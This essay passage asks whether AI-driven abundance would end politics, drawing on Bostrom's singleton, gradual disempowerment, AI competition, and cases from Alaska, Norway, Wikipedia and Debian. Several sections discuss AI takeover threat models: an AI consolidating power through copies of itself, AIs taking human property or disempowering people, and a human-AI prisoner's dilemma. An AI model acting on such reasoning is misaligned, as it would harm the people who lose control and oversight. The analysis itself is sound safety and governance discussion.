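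A defender of enhancement could reply that people would have to settle its target politically only once, after which everyone would agree and politics would end. But every new child would need the treatment, and later generations would face questions that the treatment's designers had never considered. Kavka's angels, who share their principles but apply them differently, would disagree about those questions too.

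### A fictional test

Banks's Culture novels describe a society with nearly everything that believers in the end of politics hope for. Its thirty trillion citizens are spread across a galaxy with more room than they need. Machines do all the necessary work, and superintelligent ones called Minds run the ships and habitats. Banks could make his characters do whatever he liked, so the novels are not evidence about real societies, but we can use them to consider these conditions together.

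The Culture still has politics. Banks wrote that any citizen may call a referendum on any issue, and every human and machine has one vote. On local questions, everyone who can "reasonably claim" to be affected may take part, so someone must judge which claims are reasonable. Before a war with the Idirans, a rival civilization, each ship and habitat voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and left. Many of its members stayed away after the war because the rest of the Culture would not renounce the future use of force. Although they had plenty of room to move away, doing so did not stop the war they had voted against.

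Some readers doubt that these votes matter. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) argue that the novels make "a post-political order" seem normal, with superintelligent systems governing on everyone else's behalf. Banks's essay partly supports this view. He says that votes aboard a starship are limited, and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova. If a ship decides which requests to grant, its passengers can express their wishes but have little power over what it does.

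The Culture also interferes in less advanced societies, often without their permission, and the people in those societies have no vote in its referenda. It is in the same position as the fleet that sees a distant slave colony. Banks told Strange Horizons that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing.

The Culture even designs its machines to want certain things, including to live and to understand the universe. The designers leave room for variety, and a few machines turn out badly. Banks wrote that the Culture offers these machines a choice between cooperative redesign, a more limited role and supervised exile. Such a machine can therefore accept changes to its mind or move away, but only after someone else has judged it a misfit.

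## Whether power stays divided

People's different goals keep politics going only if more than one agent can act on them, and that is doubtful aboard Banks's starships. Politics could therefore end while people still wanted different things, if one agent controlled everything or if most people had lost the means to press their claims.

### One agency at the top

A singleton, which has one agency at the top, need not be a tyranny. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) required only that the agency be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. He also counted a world whose inhabitants all came to hold the same values, since together they would act as one agency.

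A world republic could have as much politics as any democracy has now. Its citizens could pursue their own goals, form parties and vote out the government. A single ruler, whether a dictator or a machine, would leave its subjects with nothing to decide. But they would still disagree, so politics would probably return if the ruler's control weakened.

Human dictators have never had complete control, because they rule through other people. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, gives the example of a pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land. The general may decide he wants to be pharaoh himself, and the officials who govern the land may keep the taxes. Millidge thinks such problems are the main reason no ancient empire covered the world. An AI could instead send out copies of itself, which would start with exactly the same goals.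 A ruler served by such copies might face no rivals, even within its own government.

Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, which could, for example, stop arms races or a wasteful race to colonize space. But if it turned bad, so would the whole civilization. When one country is badly governed today, its people can emigrate, its rivals overtake it and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance or mind control it might last for ever.

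He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons was that political organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. This is weak evidence, because large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires dissolved.

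### Whether one system would pull ahead

AI could produce a singleton much faster if it learned to improve itself. A system that was good at AI research could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. The first developer to reach this stage might get far enough ahead to stop anyone else from catching up.

How much a head start matters depends on whether progress accelerates. Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every twelve months. A rival four months behind will always have about 80% of the leader's capability. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. After a little over 23 months, the leader's capability has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting level. The rival, still four months behind on the same path, has reached only about five times the starting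 level.

People who expect many powerful systems doubt that doublings would keep getting shorter, because new chips, power stations and experiments take time however clever the designer is. They also doubt that the leader could keep its methods secret. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, calls Robin Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of this view. Hanson has argued that progress comes from a great many small improvements that firms copy and buy from one another.

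A leader would also have to be stronger than all its rivals together. Millidge points out that this takes much more power than being stronger than any single rival, and that coalition politics happens in the gap between the two. He compares this to evolution, where the more common a species becomes, the more its competitors and predators benefit from specializing against it. This is one reason the oceans contain many kinds of plankton instead of one.

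Millidge thinks a singleton could form and would then be very hard to undo. Separate AIs might find that they did better by merging, as in the value handshakes discussed earlier. But the speed of light limits how large a single mind could grow. A signal would take several minutes to cross a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy. Copies around other stars would have to rely on their own judgment and might come to want different things. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to send them.

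### The AI frontier in late 2026

No AI developer currently has a long lead. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reported this finding in the summer of 2026, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures count models, so some of the changes may have been between models from the same company.

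Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the gap, from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI describes as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. That estimate covers only that field, so it does not show that the general gap has widened.

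The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong reasons that if the top model's lead over other models on the index really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. Percentages are hard to interpret on an index with no natural zero, but the frequent changes of leader support the same conclusion.

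None of this settles who will hold power later. If progress speeds up, a lead of seven weeks could matter more than a year's lead did in 2023. The index also ranks only models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a better one that it has not released. Companies with similar models may be able to run very different numbers of copies, depending on how many chips they own. Competition between companies also need not mean competition between states. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to fourteen. If the American government took control of the country's leading developers, they would no longer be separate competitors.

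But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A leader could not safely ignore rivals with such capabilities unless its own defences had improved just as fast.

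### How most people could lose their say

Power could also stay divided among several governments and companies while most people had no share in it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a coup or a plot by machines. In their view, economies and states serve people fairly well today because these systems cannot run without people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by doing work that someone needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen it disappear.

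Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most people get money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. If AI did the work, firms would pay the owners of AI instead, and most people would have little to spend unless somebody redistributed the money.

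States need workers to tax, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. They also need officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law. AI could replace all these people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can give their citizens less attention because they hardly need to tax them.

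Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted it. A company that insisted on having people check every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a government that kept human commanders might fear a neighbour that had replaced them. Trying to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, for example, people can afford to live, but they rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

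In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably and still hold elections, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

L Rudolf L, the blogger who feared a frozen hierarchy of wealth, makes a similar argument about incentives. He thinks states have treated people better since the industrial revolution partly because a strong state needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. Feudal lords had less reason to be kind, but they still needed living peasants. A state whose workers and soldiers were machines would not need people at all, and would have little to fear from a strike.

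Rudolf adds that money would gain the power that labour lost. At present, the rich often fail to buy the talent they want. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and gave it far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX achieved much more. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies. That is one reason he expected the hierarchy to become fixed.

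Politics would continue under these conditions among whoever still had leverage, such as the owners of AI companies, the heads of governments and perhaps the AIs themselves. Everyone else would have little say in the outcome but would have to live with it, like peasants in a medieval war of succession.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, and that they consider feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that could slow the process. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off political movements large enough to change its course. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

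Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but they would have to do so early, because workers can threaten to strike only while somebody needs their work.

### Property, law and AI advocates

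Some economists think people will always have work to sell. *Superintelligence 17* quotes Tyler Cowen, who expects rich people working with smart machines to employ many others as coaches, companions and, in effect, personal servants. This is plausible as long as people prefer human companions. But in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) doubts that such preferences will preserve much human work in the long run. He notes that the argument also assumes the customers who prefer humans will still be able to pay them.

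People who could not sell their labour might live on what they owned. *Superintelligence 17* summarizes a chapter in which Bostrom expected human owners of capital to become very wealthy if AI replaced workers and states protected property. It also quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18, with a temporary ban on selling them. Shares would protect people more than a monthly payment would, because shareholders can vote at company meetings and a government can cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares. But ownership is a legal claim, and a state that did not need its citizens would have less reason to enforce their claims against somebody more powerful.

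A defender of the law could answer that states already protect many people whose labour they do not need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who vote and whose children expect to grow old too. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and the revenue has not made it less democratic. Rights that people secure while they still have leverage may therefore outlast that leverage. However, Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway does not show how a democracy would fare if its citizens did none of these things. Rudolf regards democracy as the best thing in people's favour, but puts the share of the world's population living in a liberal democracy at only about 13%.

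AI could also undermine the vote more directly. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* observed that people generally want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to have children, and nobody to be able to buy an election. If digital minds counted as people and anyone could pay to copy one, these wishes would conflict, because a rich candidate could create more voters. A law could deny votes to copies, but then legislators would have to decide which minds count, and the copies might object.

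Ordinary people might keep their influence through AI advocates. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard can protect what they care about without doing the guarding themselves. Likewise, everyone might have an AI assistant that earns money for them and defends their interests. Carlsmith calls this picture strange and open to many objections, but thinks it shows how human values could stay competitive after human workers no longer are.

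The assistants would have to be loyal, and a company that could alter them would have power over everyone they served. Rich people could also afford more or better ones. If an owner had no vote, property or work that mattered to anyone, even a loyal and brilliant assistant would have nothing to bargain with, and the government could ignore its requests. Assistants would help people use the leverage that property and law gave them, and might also make it easier for people to organize before they lost that leverage.

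### What competition would select

Even if many AIs shared power, competition might reduce the variety of their goals. Any AI that spent resources on beauty, leisure or care for the weak could lose ground to AIs that spent everything on growth, until only those AIs remained.

Millidge answers that human values came from harsh competition. People who cooperated could defeat people who fought alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty, and societies later developed ideas such as duty and justice to keep cooperation going. He suggests that a society of competing AIs might develop something similar. He also argues that liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together, and the societies that adopted it did better than most others.

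But Millidge names several ways in which AIs might differ from the people in whom these values evolved. If one AI were far stronger than the rest, it would gain less from cooperating. If AIs could read one another's minds, they would not need a sense of honour to keep them from cheating. People follow simple rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out all the consequences of each theft. An AI that could work them out might cooperate only as long as it benefited. And just as human cooperation has done little for chickens, cooperation among AIs might not include humans.

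The plankton example is also less reassuring than it seems. It shows that competition can preserve many ways of living, but they all evolved under selection for the same thing, leaving more descendants. A world of AIs could likewise contain thousands of different strategies that all served growth.

Carlsmith distinguishes two dangers of competition. The first is an arms race, in which every side would be better off if they all stopped, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. He is fairly optimistic about such cases. The second is that holding certain values can itself be a handicap. Good values often aren't, because agents who hold them can copy their rivals' methods. A utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally used them.

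His main counterexample is an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, which he compares to a locust. It would burn up the galaxy it was in to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker would both refuse to do this, because they want to use the galaxy, and they could agree with each other not to race. Neither could make that agreement with the locust, because it would have to give up the only thing it wants. An agent can also be handicapped in more familiar ways, such as by refusing to lie or having to protect fragile human bodies.

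How serious this is depends partly on physics. If defending a galaxy is much easier than attacking it, whoever gets there first can keep it and use it as they like. Carlsmith has met people who are confident of this, but he is not. He also acknowledges that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because the locusts would need great intelligence to build their ships and might be conscious.

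Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least to stop anyone from creating locusts or letting them grow too powerful. An authority able to enforce such limits everywhere would be very close to a singleton, and he fears it could become totalitarian or stagnate. People who wanted to preserve a variety of values might therefore have to accept a single power at the top, and they would disagree about which values it should forbid.

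If nobody set limits and the locusts won, the variety of goals that sceptics rely on would disappear, but conflict could continue. Each locust would want the same galaxies for itself, as Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan. Unless the locusts merged, they would have to fight over the galaxies or divide them.

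## Politics where a good is already plentiful

No society has had plenty of everything, but some have had plenty of one good, such as public money from oil or text that anyone can copy for free. If abundance ends politics, people in these societies should quarrel less about that good. If abundance only changes what they quarrel about, they should argue less about who gets how much and more about what is right. These cases are imperfect tests, partly because the news covers quarrels but not their absence. They also involve ordinary humans, so we can't infer from them how superintelligent or re-engineered agents would behave.

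### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. By October 2026 the fund was worth $91.9 billion. It had transferred $3.8 billion to the state government, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The dividend comes out of this transfer, so a larger dividend leaves less for public services.

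Alaska law ties the annual dividend to the Permanent Fund's earnings over five years, and for decades the state paid roughly that amount. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money. The state supreme court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the legislature must appropriate the dividend like other spending. Legislators now choose the amount every year, and the governor can cut it but can't raise it.

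Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a 2026 dividend of about $3,600 per person, which would have used about half the state's savings, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). A House committee raised the figure to $3,800, but in April the full House cut it to about $1,500. Even that would have cost roughly $1 billion, or 15% of the budget's general-purpose funds, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The Senate preferred $1,000 plus a $150 energy rebate. The final budget provided $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief, with payments starting on 1 October, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

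Supporters of a smaller dividend wanted to spend more on schools or keep the savings for worse years. Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax, and Infobae's *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins ganó la gobernación de Alaska* (2026) reports that this and the dividend together have strained the state's ability to pay for basic services. Votes crossed party lines. Three Republicans helped to remove the $3,800 dividend, and one of them said the state couldn't afford it. Neal Foster, a Democrat from Nome, joined most Republicans in voting against the lower figure.

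More money calmed part of the dispute. In 2025, when funds were short, the Republican senator Robert Myers complained that Alaskans had "set up our government for 50 years now to fight over the money", as Juneau Empire's *Alaska Legislature adjourns a day early in ‘smoothest ending in 20 years’* (2025) reports. A year later, war in Iran had raised oil prices and erased an expected deficit of $500 million. For the first time in several years, the budget was not the legislature's main unresolved problem, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026). But there was still no agreement on the dividend, with proposals ranging from about $1,000 to $3,800.

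In Alaska, people get part of their income from the state, and the size of that payment is a political question. Legislators set the same payment for everyone, whereas an employer sets wages only for its own workers. A universal income paid from the profits of AI would raise the same question on a much larger scale. Alaska is a poor model of general abundance, however. A payment of $1,200 doesn't free anyone from work, and legislators have to choose between cheques, schools and savings because they can't afford as much of each as people want.

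Some Alaskans want to take the fund's money out of yearly politics. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, elected governor in November 2026, plans a constitutional amendment to tighten the limits on withdrawals. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, objects that this would protect the government's revenue but not families. He wants the constitution to guarantee the dividend and limit state spending as well. Either amendment might reduce the annual argument, but Alaskans would first have to settle who has first claim on the money.

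### What Norway's money may support

Norway's oil fund holds $2.3 trillion, about 25 times as much as Alaska's and roughly $400,000 for each Norwegian. It pays individuals no dividend but covers a quarter of public spending. Norwegians still argue about how wealth should be divided, and the wealth tax was a leading issue in their September 2025 election. They also disagree about which companies the country should profit from, and a larger fund would not settle that.

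Guidelines dating from 2004 bar the fund from investing in companies that make components for nuclear weapons or contribute to serious abuses in war. A Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends which to exclude, and the central bank's board decides. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American company Caterpillar because the Israeli army was using its machines for demolition in Gaza. The US government protested. In November, Norway's parliament voted to suspend such sales while a commission reviewed the rules.

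Dagens PS's *Förslaget* reports that Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, did not want the country's wealth fund to have to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel. Ten companies, mostly American technology giants, made up more than 20% of the value of the fund's shares. The government denied acting out of fear of upsetting Washington, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

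The review also reopened the question of nuclear weapons. According to Forbes Hrvatska's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine*, legislators from the right-wing Progress Party called it hypocritical to buy fighter jets from Lockheed Martin while forbidding the fund to own shares in the company. The Norwegian Red Cross replied that owning shares in such companies would legitimize investment in weapons of mass destruction.

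In autumn 2026 the commission sided largely with the critics of the ban. Income Magazine's *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, de 2.300 de miliarde de dolari* reports that the commission would let the fund invest in nuclear-weapons makers from allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. The commission also warned that other governments might treat ethical exclusions as political decisions and retaliate. Parliament will vote in mid-2027, and the old restrictions apply until then.

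Material interests clearly influence this dispute, since Norway needs the returns and more than half of the fund's assets are in the United States. But people who agree on the likely returns can still disagree about whether to own a company that makes nuclear weapons. The fund's growth has also given Norwegians more to decide. The fund now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so its choices affect companies and foreign governments that a small fund could have ignored.

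### One article, many copies

Copying a text leaves no less of it for anyone else, whereas a dollar that Norway spends on hospitals can't be spent on roads. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's articles, change them and publish the result. People still fight over them because each language edition normally has one article on a subject, and readers go to that one.

The physicists Taha Yasseri and János Kertész, with several colleagues, measured these fights in *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011) using the site's edit histories, which keep every version of an article. They looked for reverts, where one editor undoes another's change and restores the earlier text exactly. Many reverts only remove vandalism, so the researchers concentrated on mutual reverts, where each of two editors has undone the other's work. They scored each pair by the number of edits the less active editor had made to the article. A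 regular with 500 edits and a vandal with 2 would score 2 as a pair, while two regulars with 500 and 300 edits would score 300.

For its final measure, *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012) added up these scores and multiplied the total by the number of editors involved, so that conflicts with more editors counted for more. It left out the top pair to exclude feuds between just two people. The measure misses editors who rewrite a sentence instead of restoring an old version, and those who give up and leave.

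Most Wikipedia articles developed fairly peacefully, according to *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012). A few editors did most of the fighting, and many disputes ended in a text that both sides left alone, though some never settled. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (2013) compared ten language editions. In the English edition, the articles on George W. Bush, anarchism and Muhammad were the most disputed, followed by a list of professional wrestlers. Some of the most disputed subjects in one language had no article at all in another.

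Many of these quarrels come from outside Wikipedia, and freely available text has not ended them. Another group took the articles that editors had tagged as disputed and counted how many linked to each country's article. Countries with more of these links tended to score lower on a World Bank measure of political stability, with a correlation of −0.78.

A Wikipedia editor who loses an argument over the article on anarchism can copy the article to his own website, but hardly anyone will read it there. He and his opponents can't both decide what readers find on Wikipedia, even though each side can have its own text. Separate language editions help a little by letting groups write different accounts of the same war, but they can also leave a small community without outside critics. A 2021 Wikimedia Foundation review concluded that a group of administrators had controlled the Croatian edition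 for about a decade and slanted its coverage of history towards nationalist views.

Copying works better when people don't need to share the result. Debian is a free operating system that volunteers maintain. In 2014 they quarrelled over systemd, a program that starts and supervises the other programs on a computer. Its supporters thought it worked better than the old system, while its opponents thought it did too much and made other software depend on it. Debian's technical committee split evenly, and its chairman used his casting vote to make systemd the default. A vote of all the developers left that decision in place. In November, after that vote, some opponents announced Devuan, a copy of Debian without systemd. They released the first stable version in 2017.

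Users can now install whichever system they prefer, and neither side had to persuade the other. But although the code was free to copy, volunteers' time remained scarce, as Robbins would have expected. Devuan has a small team and takes most of its software packages from Debian, so it has to adapt to decisions in which it has no vote. Debian also kept its name and reputation.

Free copying ends disputes over who may have a thing, and lets people who disagree split up when each can use a different version. It helps much less when they must share one version, as with a technical standard or a law that applies to everyone in a territory.

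### Richer voters and their values

If wealth turns people's attention from their share of goods to their values, richer voters should already care more about values than poorer ones do. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023) proposed in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior* that values are a luxury good, meaning that richer voters give their values more weight relative to their material interests. They did not claim that the rich have stronger or better values.

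In their model, a voter's utility is [1 − *w*(*y*)]*M* + *w*(*y*)*P*. *M* measures how well policies suit the voter's material interests, *P* measures how well they suit the voter's values, and the weight *w* rises with income *y*. A higher income gives a voter with liberal moral views more to gain from low taxes, but it also makes her care less about taxes relative to her values. If the second effect is strong enough, she becomes more likely to vote for the left as she gets richer.

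Enke and colleagues tested the idea on 1,198 American voters. Respondents stated their opinions on five economic issues, such as health care and the minimum wage, and five social ones, such as abortion and immigration. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each would affect their vote. The weight on each social issue rose from 8.4 points in the lowest income category (below $10,000 a year) to 9.5 in the highest (at least $150,000). For the five social issues together, that is a rise from 42 points to 47.5, so even the richest respondents gave slightly more than half their points to economic issues.

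Voting records from two larger surveys show a similar pattern. Rich people with liberal moral views and poor people with conservative ones must both choose between their values and their material interests. The rich liberals were more than 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than the poor conservatives were to vote Republican.

The points respondents gave to single issues fit this pattern only partly. Richer respondents gave less weight to health care and the minimum wage but more to taxes on business and on rich households. Perhaps they still cared about material shares but had turned their attention to the ones that affected them. This is tentative, because a respondent who gives more points to one issue has fewer for the rest, and Enke and colleagues warn against reading much into some of the finer differences.

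All of this evidence is correlational and compares people within one country, the United States. Within a country, people with more money also rank higher. The theory says that absolute income matters, but if people turn to values because they feel secure compared with their neighbours, making everyone richer might not change their priorities. Older research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and others offers some support for the theory, since people in many countries report caring more about non-material goals as they get richer.

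*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* gives another reason for caution. It reports an experiment in which a non-profit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments left political preferences largely unchanged and did not make people more politically active. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. But the extra money would move a household up only about one of the twelve income categories in Enke's survey, which would imply a change of about a tenth of a point per issue. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the luxury-goods theory, and it can't show what effect lifelong security would have.

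### Prosperity and violence

Food has been plentiful in rich countries for several generations, and food riots have almost disappeared there. In eighteenth-century England and France, crowds regularly seized grain or forced merchants to sell it more cheaply. People in both countries still argue about food, but now more often about farm subsidies, animal welfare and genetically modified crops. Arguments over subsidies are still about who gets how much, so the subject has changed only partly.

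Richer countries also have fewer civil wars. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin studied civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They estimated that an otherwise typical country had an 18% chance of a new civil war within ten years if it was poorer than 90% of other countries, and a 1% chance if it was richer than 90%. They thought this was mainly because poor states have weak police and armies and few roads into the countryside, which makes rebellion easier. If they are right, wealth prevents civil wars partly by strengthening governments, and people in richer countries may be no more content.

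Wealth may not be the reason rich countries have fewer civil wars. Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol found in 2010 that the link between poverty and civil war disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history. Wealth has not reliably prevented wars between states either, since some of the richest countries in the world went to war in 1914.

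The source of the wealth seems to matter too. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) compared towns in Colombia during its civil war. When the price of coffee fell, violence rose most in the towns that grew it, probably because farm wages fell, which left people with less to lose by fighting and made it easier for armed groups to recruit. When the price of oil rose, paramilitary attacks increased in the towns that produced it, probably because there was more money to steal. If machines came to earn most of the world's income, the oil towns might be the closer comparison, because most income would no longer come from wages.

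## What each view implies for governance

People who expect politics to end think one competent decision-maker will eventually settle every shared question. On that view, the important task now is to give it the right goal, and politics matters only until someone has done so. People who expect politics to continue think disagreement about goals will persist, so we need institutions we can use for as long as it does.

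### Getting the goal right once

Somebody has to write the AI's goal, whether that is the company that builds the most capable AI, the company's government, or an assembly from many countries, and each would probably write a different one. The losers could not hope to reverse the choice at the next election, so they would have far more at stake than in ordinary politics. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, warns that this could start a war. A nuclear power that believed a rival would take over the world with AI would have a reason to strike first, even if the takeover was impossible. Coherent extrapolated volition would keep programmers from writing in their own wishes, but they would still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how.

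Voters can remove a government that makes a mistake, but nobody could remove a decider that had no rivals. If its designers told it to keep people healthy and safe but forgot to mention privacy, it might put cameras in people's bedrooms. It would understand their complaints, but it would take the cameras down only if its goal gave some weight to complaints.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest a safeguard for minds that can be edited, in which an earlier saved version of the mind would observe the effects of each change and could veto it. This might catch a decider that had drifted from its original goal. It would not catch a mistake in the original goal, because the saved version would share that mistake.

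A transitional authority also needs a reason to give up power. Lenin expected the workers' state to wither away, but the one he founded became larger and stronger. For about three centuries, the Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and the dictators stepped down. But Julius Caesar had already defeated his rivals in a civil war when he became dictator for life in 44 BC. An authority set up to suppress every rival would likewise face no rival strong enough to make it step down.

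Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AIs that would permanently enforce an agreement. A treaty bot could hold the authority to a date for handing over power. Two parties that distrust each other could build the bot together. If one was skilled enough to hide a flaw from the other, the less skilled party could instead design the bot, if it was able to, and let the more skilled one inspect it. But a bot could enforce tyranny as reliably as minority rights, and somebody would have to install it before the authority became strong enough to refuse.

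### Rules for people who keep disagreeing

If people still have different ends, they need something closer to a constitution. Minorities need rights because they may lose every vote on the matters they care about most. A single ruler who controlled the courts and the army could ignore those rights, so power has to stay divided. People who can live apart need a way to leave. Later generations need a way to change the rules, because no drafter can foresee what AI will make possible.

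Governments also need rules for claiming new resources, because growth alone could upset a balance of power. Suppose two countries start out equal. One gets access to space, and its economy doubles every year, while the other's doubles every ten years. After a decade the first economy is 512 times as large as the second, and neither country has attacked the other or broken a treaty. Bostrom and Shulman think such a race may be more likely than an immediate, destructive war, and that the winner could then easily coerce the loser. They want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty before the race begins.

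### Sharing law instead of values

Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that humans and AIs need to share a legal system but not a set of values. He points out that people who had to move to another country would look for a place where they could prosper without fear of theft or violence, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. He thinks we should choose our future robots by the same test. While robots are about as capable as people, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are far more capable, he expects us to retire, as described earlier, and live comfortably off property protected by the law the robots use among themselves.

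*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a LessWrong post, replies that shared values would in principle be far better, because trading with the world economy is much less pleasant than having a world economy that wants above all to please you. This is true of the best case, but Hanson was more concerned with what people could achieve. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he criticized the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that we could prove would always have benign values and would pass them on to every system they created. Hanson thought this would require very strict control over all later generations, and that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

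The harder problem for Hanson is why powerful AIs would obey the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* considers when they would gain by taking people's property. Roughly, they would gain if they could use it enough better than its owners to make up for what they would lose by stealing it. They might lose a great deal if the theft undermined rules that the AIs needed among themselves. But they could also write those rules to exclude humans. European settlers in the Americas, for example, enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

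Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs legal rights to make humans safer. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, no matter what the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Whatever the other side does, a side gets 1 more by attacking than by keeping the peace.

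Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, as companies can. If trade under those rights raised the value of peace from 3 to 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected an attack, since it would get 1 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful, so the two sides would also need some reason to trust each other. The gain from trade would disappear if humans one day had nothing that AIs wanted to buy.

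Hanson himself saw another danger, that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which everyone else prospers. Contract and property rights do not settle whether AIs should have a vote, and neither proposal would give a legislature guidance on the many laws unrelated to trade.

### Voluntary cooperation among many intelligences

Foresight Institute's chapter argues for extending today's voluntary cooperation to AIs instead of building one AI with the right values. It describes civilization as a kind of superintelligence already, because markets and institutions combine the knowledge of people who pursue different goals. Its model for keeping power in check is the US Constitution, whose drafters gave each official only the powers the job required and set institutions against one another. This slows government down, which the chapter considers a benefit of the design.

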